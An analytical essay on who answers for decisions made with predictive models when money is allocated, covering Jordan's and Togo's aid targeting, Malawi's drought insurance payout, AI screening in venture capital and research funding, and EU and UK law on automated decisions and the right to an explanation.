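An appeal is most useful when the fund's data are wrong. The fund's staff visit homes, in person or by video, and if they correct a family's record, the algorithm ranks the family again. This would help someone who has sold a car that still appears in the government's records, but it does little for a family whose data are correct and whose circumstances the formula measures badly. One Jordanian woman with an Egyptian husband and four children applied again after an emergency round of payments ended, and the algorithm counted her as a household of one. The fund refused her three times. When she appealed online, it confirmed its decision without giving a reason.

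The fund defended the 57 indicators as a way to measure several dimensions of poverty. It had already limited the algorithm to ranking, after people complained that using it to set the size of each payment was arbitrary and confusing. The World Bank described Takaful as "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty in Jordan. The Bank was helping the fund refine the algorithm and expected to disclose the results of an evaluation in July 2023, but it does not appear to have published them.

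Monthly aid now reaches more people. In November 2026, Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* (2026) reported that the National Aid Fund was supporting nearly 1.2 million people in about 250,000 households. This total covers all the fund's monthly programmes, so it is not directly comparable with Takaful's 120,000 places in 2022.

That September, the fund's director said its budget was comfortable and could meet every application, according to Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*. If she meant every eligible family, the ranking should matter much less than it did in 2022, and most refusals would now come from the eligibility rules, including those on cars and businesses. Payments ranged from 40 to 136 dinars a month, as they had in 2022.

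The fund also stops payments to 1,500 to 1,700 households a month, according to Khaberni's *الاردن .. المعونة الوطنية* (2026). Some no longer need the money, such as the families in Ammon News' *2,778 families exit National Aid support after members secure jobs, Ministry says* (2026), who left after a member found work through a national employment programme. Others may have lost their payments because of an outdated record. They need a fast appeal more than new applicants do, because they have already budgeted for the money.

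### Governments, donors and technical partners

| Question | Novissi's rural programme | Takaful |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tool? | The government, with GiveDirectly and the researchers | The National Aid Fund, with advice from the World Bank and other donors |
| Who set the criterion? | The government chose whom to prioritise; the researchers chose how to measure poverty | The fund chose the indicators and weights |
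| Who looked at the refusals? | The researchers, through a survey of a sample; no individual check described | The fund's staff, on appeal |
| Who signed? | No named official; the process was fully digital | No named official; the fund notified applicants |
| Where could a refused person complain? | No route described for contesting a score | The fund itself |

When Human Rights Watch asked Jordan's donors about the algorithm, several distanced themselves from it. UNICEF said the government fully owned the programme and that it gave only technical advice. The World Food Programme said it had no active or direct role in supporting the algorithm, though it had helped set up payments and the complaints system. The US aid agency said it had mainly funded emergency payments. Britain's foreign ministry had helped pay for the evaluation of the algorithm.

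Each of these replies may be accurate, but together they show Thompson's problem of many hands. The Bank, UNICEF, the World Food Programme and several aid agencies all belonged to a working group that advised the fund, including on how to improve the algorithm. On Kiener's view, each owes an explanation for its own part. An aid agency that only paid for cash transfers could have asked how many poor families the ranking missed before sending the money, even though it did not choose how much weight the algorithm gave to an old car.

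The World Bank had more influence than the others because it was both lender and technical adviser. It could make publication of the error rates a condition of its loans. The Jordanian government said a simulation run by the Bank showed that the formula estimated households' poverty well, but outsiders could not judge how well without the figures.

In Togo, the researchers published their model's error rates in *Nature* and reported that it missed more than half of the poorest people. Other researchers, the government and donors can therefore question the results. But the same researchers designed and evaluated the method, and their article does not describe how someone with a wrong score could get it corrected. Jordan had an appeal process for individuals but no published error rate. A programme needs both, because an appeal can correct one family's record, while published error rates can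 show that the whole formula is failing.

### The case for prediction and the right to contest it

Supporters of these systems argue that every way of targeting aid excludes some poor people, so critics should compare the model with the alternatives, not with perfection. The evidence from Togo supports them. Paying people in the poorest prefectures or cantons, or extending the rule used in Lomé, would have left more of the poorest people without money than using the model did.

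A universal payment would avoid the ranking, but the amount each person receives depends on the budget. Sharing Novissi's $4 million among all 154,238 registrants would have given each about $26 in total. In the researchers' simulation, which gives most weight to gains for the poorest, every targeting method did better than a universal payment if the government chose the number of recipients well. Human Rights Watch disputes the assumption that the budget is fixed. It cites an estimate that modest benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities in Jordan would cost less than 1% of GDP in the first year, rising to slightly over 2% by 2035. Poor adults outside those groups would still depend on another programme.

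A low average error justifies the choice of method to a ministry or donor, but it does not tell B, in the earlier example, why she was refused or give her a way to show that the prediction was wrong. Under a rule based on cantons or occupations, she could at least check whether officials had applied it correctly. With a phone model, she would not know which calls counted against her, and a phone company would hold the relevant records. In Jordan, she could correct a government record if she knew what it contained, but parliament was still debating a data protection law when Human Rights Watch published its findings.

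Governments have a reason to keep parts of the formula secret, because people might change their behaviour to get a better score. In one Jordanian village, an activist said he had registered six or seven neighbours' cars in his own name to help them qualify. Secrecy did not prevent this, since they did it without knowing the weights. Secrecy also encouraged suspicion. Nine people told Human Rights Watch they believed connections or corruption affected the selection, though the organisation could not verify this. Governments often adopt a formula partly to prevent favouritism, and they lose some of that benefit if applicants cannot tell that it has worked.

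The fund could tell each refused family what data it holds about them and which items lowered their priority, without publishing every weight. Families could then correct a wrong car record or household size. This would not be enough for a phone model with hundreds of inputs. People refused aid under such a model need another way to prove their poverty, such as a home visit or a short interview.

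A programme also needs to reserve money for appeals, since it cannot pay someone who wins after the budget is spent. A programme with 290 places could fill 270 from the model's ranking and keep 20 for appeals. On Togo's figures, fewer than half of the payments went to the poorest group, and the last 20 people chosen from the ranking would probably be no more likely to belong to that group than the average recipient. If interviewers chose correctly at least half the time, using those 20 places for appeals would reach at least as many of the poorest people, though the programme would also have to pay for the interviews.

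## Capital tied to a model: Malawi's drought insurance and venture funds

Programmes in Togo and Jordan used models to rank people and paid those at the top. In 2015, Malawi's government bought an insurance policy under which a model's estimate would directly trigger the payout. When a severe drought followed, the model estimated that almost nobody had been affected, and it took months to change the result. In venture capital, a model suggests young companies to consider, and in nearly all funds people decide whether to invest.

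### How rainfall became a payout

African Risk Capacity (ARC) is an African Union agency that helps governments prepare for disasters, and its affiliated company sells them insurance. Malawi's policy was parametric, meaning the payout depended on an index calculated from rainfall, not on an inspection of losses. Such a policy can pay quickly, and a government gains nothing by exaggerating the damage.

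The index came from ARC's software, Africa RiskView. This is a predictive model but not machine learning, because specialists choose its rules and assumptions instead of having an algorithm learn them from data. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes how it worked in Malawi:

1. Satellite data gave the rainfall for each ten-day period. The model assumed that maize started growing after a period with 20 mm of rain.
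2. The model compared the available water with what the maize needed at each stage of growth. Up to 50 mm of unused rain could carry over into the next period.
3. It compared each district's result with the median of the previous five seasons. Only districts below that median counted as having a drought.
4. For those districts, it used fixed data on people's vulnerability to estimate how many the drought had affected.
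5. It converted that number into the cost of helping them.

Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. The policy would pay out if the model estimated that the drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, at a cost of more than $58.58 million, or about $42 per person. ARC would then pay about 27% of the cost above that threshold, up to $30 million. The table applies these terms to several estimates, assuming a constant cost per person.

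| People affected, according to the model | Response cost | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 20,594 (the first result) | $0.9m | None |
| 1.39 million (the threshold) | $58.6m | None |
| 2.1 million (close to the corrected result) | $88.5m | $8.1m |
| 4 million | $169m | $29.7m |
| 6.5 million (the official count in May 2016) | $274m | $30m (the maximum) |

The government and its partners put the cost of the whole emergency response at $395 million. Even if the model had matched the official count, the policy would have covered less than 8% of that cost.

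### Why the model showed almost no drought

Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May a national committee working with UN agencies found that 6.5 million people, in a country of about 17 million, would need food aid. It later raised the figure to 6.7 million. Africa RiskView estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, all in two central districts, although the committee's field studies had found the south worst hit.

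The model's main error was the assumption that farmers grew maize varieties that take 120 to 140 days to mature. Researchers from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources found that about 60% of the crop was hybrid maize that matures in 90 days. A shorter season leaves less time for later rain to make up for a dry spell.

Suppose that maize needs 40 mm of water in every ten-day period, and that three periods bring no rain while the others bring exactly enough. A 90-day variety gets enough water in six of its nine periods, which is 67% of its total need. A 130-day variety gets enough in ten of 13, or 77%. If a normal season provides 75%, the same weather counts as a drought for the first variety but not for the second.

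Correcting the maize assumption raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million. An interim analysis by ARC suggested that the modellers made the mistake because they had focused on matching past droughts rather than current farming. The change in crops was foreseeable, since the government and its donors had been encouraging farmers to plant hybrid maize.

The corrected figure was still less than a third of the official one. One reason is that most of the five seasons used for comparison had been drier than the long-run average, so a bad year could look normal, and only two districts fell below the benchmark. The model also left out the effects of rising food prices and the previous year's floods and drought. But part of the difference was intentional, because the policy covered only the effects of one season's drought, while the committee counted everyone who would need food,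 whatever the cause. The gap between 20,594 and 6.5 million therefore overstates the model's error.

### Who approved the assumptions

African Risk Capacity (ARC) and the government agreed on the type of maize when they adapted the model to Malawi. In its reply to ActionAid, ARC says the member state leads this yearly process. Lars Thunell, the chair of ARC's insurance company, said the case showed the need for more care in "validating national input data", according to Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*. His wording attributes the mistake largely to Malawi.

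Malawian officials told Reeves that they had less control than this implies. They wanted to use rain gauge readings but could choose only among three sets of satellite data. ARC found that the satellite data agreed with the gauges, so this limit probably made little difference. The officials also wanted separate cover for different regions. ARC said that this came up but that the two sides did not discuss it thoroughly. More worryingly, the government's experts repeatedly asked for more training to understand the model.

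Some government experts said they had advised against buying the policy, but that the decision-makers felt they should follow the advice of the World Bank and G7 members. So Malawi approved assumptions it was poorly equipped to check. ARC had the modelling expertise and could have commissioned a survey of farmers before the season, as it did afterwards. Both have to answer for the maize assumption, but ARC had the better chance of catching the error. ARC says it now takes extra steps to verify what countries enter into the model.

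### Who could reopen the result

ARC confirmed to ActionAid that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision. A senior Malawian official said ARC's secretariat turned down a request for a review, so the government had to take its case to the board. ARC says it recognised the problem immediately and started a technical review, which included the university's survey.

They also disagree about how the payment came about. In September 2016 a newspaper reported that Malawi's finance minister had announced an agreement on $4 million, which suggests bargaining. In November ARC announced a payout of $8.1 million, denied any negotiation, and said the corrected data had triggered the payment under the terms of the contract.

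The policy's formula gives $8.1 million for a little over 2 million people, which supports ARC on the amount. The model calculated the results with and without the correction, but people had to decide whether to correct the policy after the season had ended. The members of ARC's insurance company approved the change unanimously. They were the African governments that held policies and two donors, Britain's Department for International Development and the German development bank KfW. Earlier that month, the German government had said that it did not want to set a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met.

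Malawi had expected any payout in May 2016, in time to start distributing food by August, but the money arrived in January 2017. ARC had to approve the government's spending plan before releasing it, according to Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated*. ARC expected the money to help 810,000 people, or about $10 each.

Unlike the government, hungry households had no contract and no access to the insurer's board. The rural communities that ActionAid interviewed knew nothing about the policy. The households' best hope was that journalists and campaigners would press the government to challenge the result, and some did.

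ARC and its members could agree on a review clause before the season starts. If the official count were, say, ten times the model's estimate, independent experts would have a month to check the assumptions. They should correct the model's inputs rather than simply adopt the official count, which a government could inflate. Reinsurers, which had taken on more than half of ARC's drought risk that year, might charge more for the added uncertainty. However, even a clause with a high threshold would have applied in Malawi, where the official count was more than 300 times the model's.

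ARC's policies have paid out in other seasons, including later ones in Malawi. Three of the four countries that bought its first policies, for the 2014 season, received $26.3 million after paying $8 million in premiums, and ARC says the model's results there closely matched events. Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17 but later returned. It received $11.2 million in August 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. African Risk Capacity's *Malawi Payout July 2025* (2025) records another $3.4 million for the 2024–25 season. The two payments to Malawi show that the trigger can work, but not how accurately the model counted the people affected.

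### How venture funds use models

A venture capital fund invests in young companies, most of which will fail, hoping that a few will grow enormously. The partners who run the fund choose the companies. Most of the money comes from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments.

EQT Ventures, a large European venture investor, launched the Motherbrain platform in 2016 to search for promising companies. Its head of AI, Alexander Fred-Ojala, explains in Tech.eu's *How EQT uses AI to see the startup world differently* (2025) that the firm has long used signs such as website traffic to predict which companies are growing. It now also uses language models to process public documents and its own notes from earlier meetings. The system ranks companies by their progress, foundations and relevance to EQT, and staff can see the reasons for a ranking.

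Seeing the reasons for a high score helps staff question it. It helps less with a company ranked so low that nobody looks at it, or one with little information online. The interview does not cover how often staff check low-ranked companies, or whether a founder can correct a mistake in the data.

Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, found a similar division of labour across the industry. They interviewed 30 people at firms that make heavy use of AI, so the results do not describe the average fund. Most of the data-driven firms set a minimum score that a company must reach before a person considers it. One firm's system reduces about a thousand companies a week to a few dozen. At another, only the top 5% to 7% of founding teams get a partner's direct attention.

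In nearly all of these firms, only people vote on investments. Interviewees said that limited partners expect traceable reasons and an accountable person. Partners sign off on the companies that receive money, but none has to sign off on rejecting a company that falls below the threshold, just as no reviewer at CRANE had to answer for the proposals its tool rejected.

### An algorithm with a vote

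In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in research on ageing, announced that it had appointed an algorithm to its board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that the program, VITAL, would be the board's sixth member and vote on investments. Aging Analytics, a British company, had developed it to analyse data on life science companies.

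VITAL was a real tool, but there is little evidence that it had a director's powers. Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told Business Insider that the goal of the announcement was "to draw attention" to developing VITAL as an independent decision-maker. In *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm's board of directors*, Klee cited a BBC report that VITAL had approved two investments, but added that most technology writers and experts saw the appointment as something of a publicity stunt.

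The newsletter Things That Caught My Attention found that the press release cited Business Insider, which cited another news site, which cited the press release. It also noted that voting on investments is very different from being a director. A firm can decide to invest only when a program recommends it, but the people who adopt that rule remain responsible for it. *At the crossroads of people and technology* (Landenberger, 2019) reports that five years later the firm still credited VITAL with making better decisions than its human colleagues.

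Two firms in the study by Hellmann and colleagues have since gone further in practice. One counts its model as a member of the investment committee alongside two partners and considers a deal only if the model's signal is positive, so the model can block an investment but cannot make one alone. The other has no conventional committee and invests when several models agree. It never leads an investment round and accepts only predefined terms, so it relies partly on the lead investor's judgement.

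### Imperial College's search for climate research

Imperial College London has used a similar search to give away money. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, an article in *Science*, describes an unexpected email offering £35,000 for research to Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh who engineers bacteria to turn disposable cutlery into acetone. At first she did not really understand what the email was.

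The offer came from the Climate Solutions Catalyst, a trial programme at Imperial. The Quadrature Climate Foundation supports it, according to the Grantham Institute's *From the lab to zero emissions* (2025). The programme's tool, ALMa, looks for published research that could become a climate technology, including work by people who would never have applied for this kind of help.

Quilodrán-Casas (2025), in *Unearthing the soul of climate innovation*, explains how he and his colleagues built the system. They first sorted abstracts into promising inventions, irrelevant work and background reading. A language model labelled most of the abstracts, and people corrected its mistakes. The team used these examples to train a classifier, which also predicted whether a patent had cited the paper. They then downloaded 10,000 abstracts from 13 British universities and searched the roughly 7,000 that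 met their conditions for work on cleaner chemical catalysts.

A language model answered set questions about each promising paper, such as how close the idea was to practical use and how much it could reduce emissions. The team turned the answers into a score. Chris Waite, a colleague, made a separate selection. The team took the top 160 papers from each method and kept the 83 that appeared on both lists.

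The "la Caixa" Foundation rejects a proposal only if the models and both checkers agree, whereas Imperial kept a paper only if the model and Waite agreed. Of the 160 papers in the model's top group, 77 were not in Waite's, and the same number in Waite's were not in the model's. Requiring agreement to keep a paper saved effort, but it removed the papers on which the human and the model disagreed, which may have included the least conventional ideas.

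The team found 50 researchers it could contact, favouring those early in their careers. Alhadeff and Waite (2026) report in *Lessons learned* that the programme invited the researchers behind the highest-scoring papers to apply, and that a panel of experts then helped choose three teams. Each team received £35,000 and five months of support. Alhadeff and Waite say the search found promising people outside the best-connected universities who had not tried to commercialise their work.

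This is a good use of a model, because it added candidates instead of removing people who had already applied. But a researcher whose paper ALMa ranked too low would never know there had been a competition, and the programme's accounts describe no way to ask for a review.

### Do models choose better than investors?

Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, compared investors' choices with an algorithm's predictions for more than 16,000 startups that had received over $9 billion in total. The startups had passed through leading accelerator programmes between 2009 and 2016, according to Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments*. In his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), Davenport classes about half of the investments as predictably bad, meaning that information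 available at the time implied a lower return than the investors could easily have got elsewhere. He put the cost at more than $900 million, or about ten percentage points of return, and suggested that investors had relied too much on founders' backgrounds.

Investors often reply that an algorithm cannot detect a founder's passion. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport calls this overconfidence. Investors who already earn good returns find it hard to see how much more they could have earned.

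Companies that investors passed over are harder to study because a fund's files seldom show what became of them. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, solved this with French government survey and tax data on 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010, whether or not a venture fund had backed them. They trained a model on the three earlier cohorts, using only facts available when each company started, and tested it on the companies founded in 2010.

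The model's predictions often matched investors' choices. The typical company they backed had a higher predicted chance of a sale or stock market listing than 83% of all companies. But investors also backed some companies that the model correctly predicted would do badly, and missed others that it correctly predicted would do well. Dropping the half of their portfolio with the weakest predictions would have raised the estimated return multiple by 40%. Choosing the companies with the strongest predictions in the same industries and places as the funded ones would have raised it by 50%.

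Investors also gave too much weight to some characteristics associated with success. Compared with what the predictions justified, men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding, founders based in Paris twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools three times as likely.

The estimates of lost returns are less certain than the patterns. Companies without venture funding have no investment return to measure, so Lyonnet and Stern estimated one. Some founders may not have wanted an investor, although the gap remained when the researchers looked only at companies similar to those that seek funding. The comparison may also make investors' choices look better than they were, because the companies they chose benefited from their money and advice.

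Newer language models also do well in tests of predicting which founders will succeed. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them. In the benchmark, the market's average success rate is 1.9%. Leading venture firms reach about 5.5%, or 2.9 times that rate, and DeepSeek-V3 reached over 11%, more than six times the rate. Most of its picks still failed, and the figure does not show how many successful founders it missed. A model may also recognise a famous founder from its training data, so the result depends on how well the test hides founders' identities.

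Evidence from funds that use AI is less encouraging. Hellmann and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Maxime Bonelli, who found that these funds shifted towards startups resembling past successes. They became better at predicting common outcomes, such as whether a company would raise more money, but worse at finding breakthrough innovations.

This can lower returns even when fewer of the fund's companies fail. Suppose a fund invests £1 million in each of 20 companies. Without a model, 14 fail, five return £3 million each and one returns £50 million, for a total of £65 million. With a model, only eight fail and 12 return £3 million each, for a total of £36 million. The model doubles the success rate from 30% to 60%, but the fund misses the company that would have returned £50 million.

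Bonelli's result is consistent with the French study. Lyonnet and Stern trained their model on all kinds of new companies, while a model trained on a fund's own past investments will tend to repeat that fund's preferences. A model's performance therefore depends heavily on whether its training data include the companies that investors turned down.

### Who answers for losses

The law holds people and firms responsible for an investment, whatever software they use. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Hong Kong also allows companies to be directors in some cases, but not programs. VITAL could not have been a legal director in either place, and a court could not have made it pay for a bad decision.

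Delaware's rule does not cover every decision in a venture fund. Most American funds are limited partnerships, and the general partner that runs one can be a company. The fund's investors then rely on the partnership agreement and the duties the manager owes.

Under US federal law, an investment adviser owes its client, normally the fund, duties of care and loyalty. The adviser must have a reasonable basis for its advice and may not put its own interests ahead of the client's. Delaware lets partnership agreements reduce or remove many duties that state law would otherwise impose, so limited partners' rights vary from fund to fund. EU rules require fund managers to act in the best interests of the fund or its investors.

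None of these duties guarantees a profit. Most startups fail, so a loss alone is weak evidence of carelessness. A manager who had tested a model, understood its limits and considered its output would be in a much stronger position than one who followed a score nobody at the firm could explain. Limited partners can also refuse to invest in the manager's next fund, which is often a more realistic threat than a lawsuit.

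Britain's Senior Managers regime makes it easier to find the person responsible inside a regulated financial firm. It began with banks in 2016 and expanded to most other authorised firms in 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can take action against a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager responsible for choosing investments could not avoid such action by saying that a model had made the choice.

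This deals well with the problem of many hands, because the firm has to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. But the regime applies only to authorised firms, and rejecting a promising company does not normally break the regulator's rules.

None of these duties is owed to a founder the fund passed over. Charity trustees' duties similarly give an unsuccessful applicant no right to a grant. A founder may have a claim under discrimination law, or some right under data protection law to information about a personal score, but has no general right to a careful assessment or an explanation.

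Limited partners do have a reason to care about these founders, because missing a very successful company costs them far more than backing one that fails. They could require the manager to keep a list of the companies the model screened out and check every few years how those companies have done. This is easier for a venture fund than for a research council, since many countries publish company accounts. A founder would still get no remedy, but the fund would learn which kinds of company its model wrongly screens out.

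## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, people sometimes have a right to an explanation when a model has scored them personally. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision, even though a bank refuses the loan.

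SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave alike. SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

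OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

### Why the score was the decision

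Article 22 applies if three conditions are met, and the Court found that SCHUFA's score met all of them.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court interpreted it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score was a form of profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.
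3. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases.

The Court applied the second condition to the score, not to the bank's refusal, so a bank employee who read OQ's file before refusing her would not have made the score any less automated. The bank's behaviour mattered only for the third condition, as evidence of how much the score affected her. The Court's test was whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

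The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Dividing the work between two companies would then create an accountability gap. In the NEH case, McMahon closed a similar gap by holding the government responsible for ChatGPT's labels. The SCHUFA judgment goes further in one respect, because it makes the supplier of the score answerable too.

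The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", but it relied on a finding about people with low scores. Careful treatment of applicants with high scores would not have changed that finding. For a funder that uses triage, the nearest equivalent is the share of low-scoring applications it rejects.

### What Article 22 requires

If Article 22 applies, the automated decision is unlawful even if the person doesn't complain, unless it falls under one of three exceptions. A funder would find each of them difficult to use.

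The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person. A funder whose staff read every application last year would struggle to show that automation is necessary. The second exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given, so the funder would need to offer applicants a human assessment that does not put them at a disadvantage. The third is a law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. A public research council might obtain such a law, but a private foundation is unlikely to.

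Even under an exception, people must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. They are also entitled to know that the decision is automated and to meaningful information about the logic involved. A law that authorises automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts, to determine whether Germany's law on scoring met these conditions.

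### Explaining a score

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her equal weight and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

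In February 2025 the Court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and why it produced its result. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It has to explain which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

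Suppose a fellowship model gives an applicant 58 points, two below the cutoff. The funder could tell her that the model counted nine years since her doctorate and that she would have passed with seven. If she had spent two of those years on parental leave, she could then contest the count.

Such an explanation is harder to give when a language model has scored a forty-page proposal. Changing a phrase might raise the score without revealing anything useful about the science. The Court did not accept complexity as an excuse, so a funder that cannot explain its model should not let the model make the decision.

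A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. If these rules had applied to Jordan's aid fund, which refused to disclose the weights in its formula, the fund would have had to show them to a regulator or court.

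These rights can take a long time to enforce. OQ complained in October 2018, more than five years before the Court's judgment. CK won a ruling in Austria in October 2019, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it because they thought Dun & Bradstreet had already given her enough information. By the time a grant applicant won a similar case, the funder would probably have spent the money.

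### Three invented funders

Three hypothetical funders in the EU each receive 1,000 fellowship applications from individual researchers, and a model gives 200 of each funder's applications a low score.

| Funder | What staff do with the 200 | Rejected before full review | Is the score the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An officer looks at each flag and confirms nearly all of them | 196 (98%) | Probably |
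| B | Two experts read each application and overturn many flags | 120 (60%) | Probably not |
| C | Reviewers read them last, but read all 1,000 | None | No, unless the reading order affects who wins |

Funder A most resembles the bank in the SCHUFA case. It might argue that its officer agrees with the model because the model is usually right. To support this, it could give the officer a mix of flagged and unflagged applications without the scores. If the officer rejected nearly the same ones, that would be evidence of independent judgement. But the Court relied on how often low scores led to refusals, not on whether the bank had good reasons to agree, so this evidence might not be enough.

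The source of A's model also matters. If an outside company supplies the scores, the parallel with SCHUFA is close. If A built the model itself, it has all the information needed to explain a score, and the Court's concern about dividing the work between two companies largely disappears. A judge might then focus on whether A's officer played a real part in the rejections, which would be hard to show if the officer confirmed 196 flags in an afternoon.

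Funder B is in a stronger position, much like the "la Caixa" Foundation, whose checkers overturned 38% of the flags in 2025. But the overall overturn rate can hide how B treats the lowest-scoring applicants. Suppose its experts read only the 100 applications nearest the cutoff and reinstate 80, while B rejects the other 100 unread. The overturn rate is still 40%, but the model has made the decision for the lowest 100 applicants.

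Funder C is the safest if its reviewers read every application with equal care. If they stop once they have found enough good ones, the applications at the end of the queue lose because of their scores. Tired reviewers might also be harsher towards the last applications they read. C could check by putting a random fifth of the applications in a random order and seeing whether those that reviewers read late do worse.

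### Can a lead applicant use the right?

The GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), so a university, charity or company that a funder refuses has no right of its own under Article 22. This excludes most applicants to foundations and the formal recipients of many research grants.

Research proposals also have a named leader, whose position is less clear. The leader's CV and publication list are personal data, and the text of the proposal may be too. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, partly because they reflected the candidate's knowledge and thinking. One could say the same of a research plan. Losing a grant can also cost a researcher a job or the chance to run a laboratory, which is arguably at least as significant as losing a phone contract. (The Court did not have to decide whether CK's €10 contract was significant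 enough.)

The funder could reply that it assessed a project and that the money would have gone to a university. This is a good answer if the model read an anonymised project description and the leader has a permanent post. It is much weaker if the model scored the leader's track record, or if the refusal affects the leader personally. For example, the "la Caixa" Foundation bars leaders rejected at its screening stage from leading another proposal in the next round.

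The Court does not appear to have decided a case about grants, so a lead applicant cannot be sure of winning. Applicants would have a stronger case if funders followed Rees and Wilsdon's suggestion to give more weight to profiles of applicants, because building such a profile with AI is much closer to what SCHUFA does than scoring a research plan is.

A lead applicant also has the simpler option of asking a funder for the data it holds about them, including any personal score, and having factual errors corrected. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data even when a human made the decision. This would not reopen the decision, but it might provide evidence for a complaint.

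### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Adding a human check can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it does not change whether a system is high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples that help show which funding decisions the Act covers.

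| Use of the system | Position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A public agency ranks people for income support when resources are limited | High-risk |
| A public agency flags people's benefit claims for staff to investigate | High-risk |
| A lender assesses whether a person can repay a loan, including a subsidised public loan | High-risk |
| A scholarship programme determines eligibility from a student's finances | High-risk |
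| An agency assesses companies' claims for reimbursement | Outside the benefits category |
| A buyer evaluates tenders or proposals | Outside the recruitment category, unless the system in effect evaluates or selects a self-employed person |

Ordinary research grants to universities are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. This supports the "la Caixa" Foundation's view that screening proposals is not a high-risk use, particularly as its models receive no personal details. A system that ranks people for fellowships could be high-risk, since a fellowship may provide a place to study or a job, and the Act covers both admissions and recruitment.

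A system like the one in Jordan would probably be high-risk if an EU government used it, provided its formula counted as AI under the Act. A private foundation using the same system to give hardship grants would fall outside the benefits category unless it was acting for a public authority, a difference that would seem arbitrary to a family that needs the money.

Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a healthcare benefit, as long as the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports.

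An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Under the Act's original text (European Union, 2024), it must tell people if the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, without having to show that the decision was fully automated. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can override it and remain aware of automation bias.

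None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. For the uses in the table, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems that were already on the market, unless the design changes significantly before then. For now, a person refused money in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

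### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

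The Act also removed the general ban on such decisions. Funder A could let its model reject people in Britain without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but it would have to tell them about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits still apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

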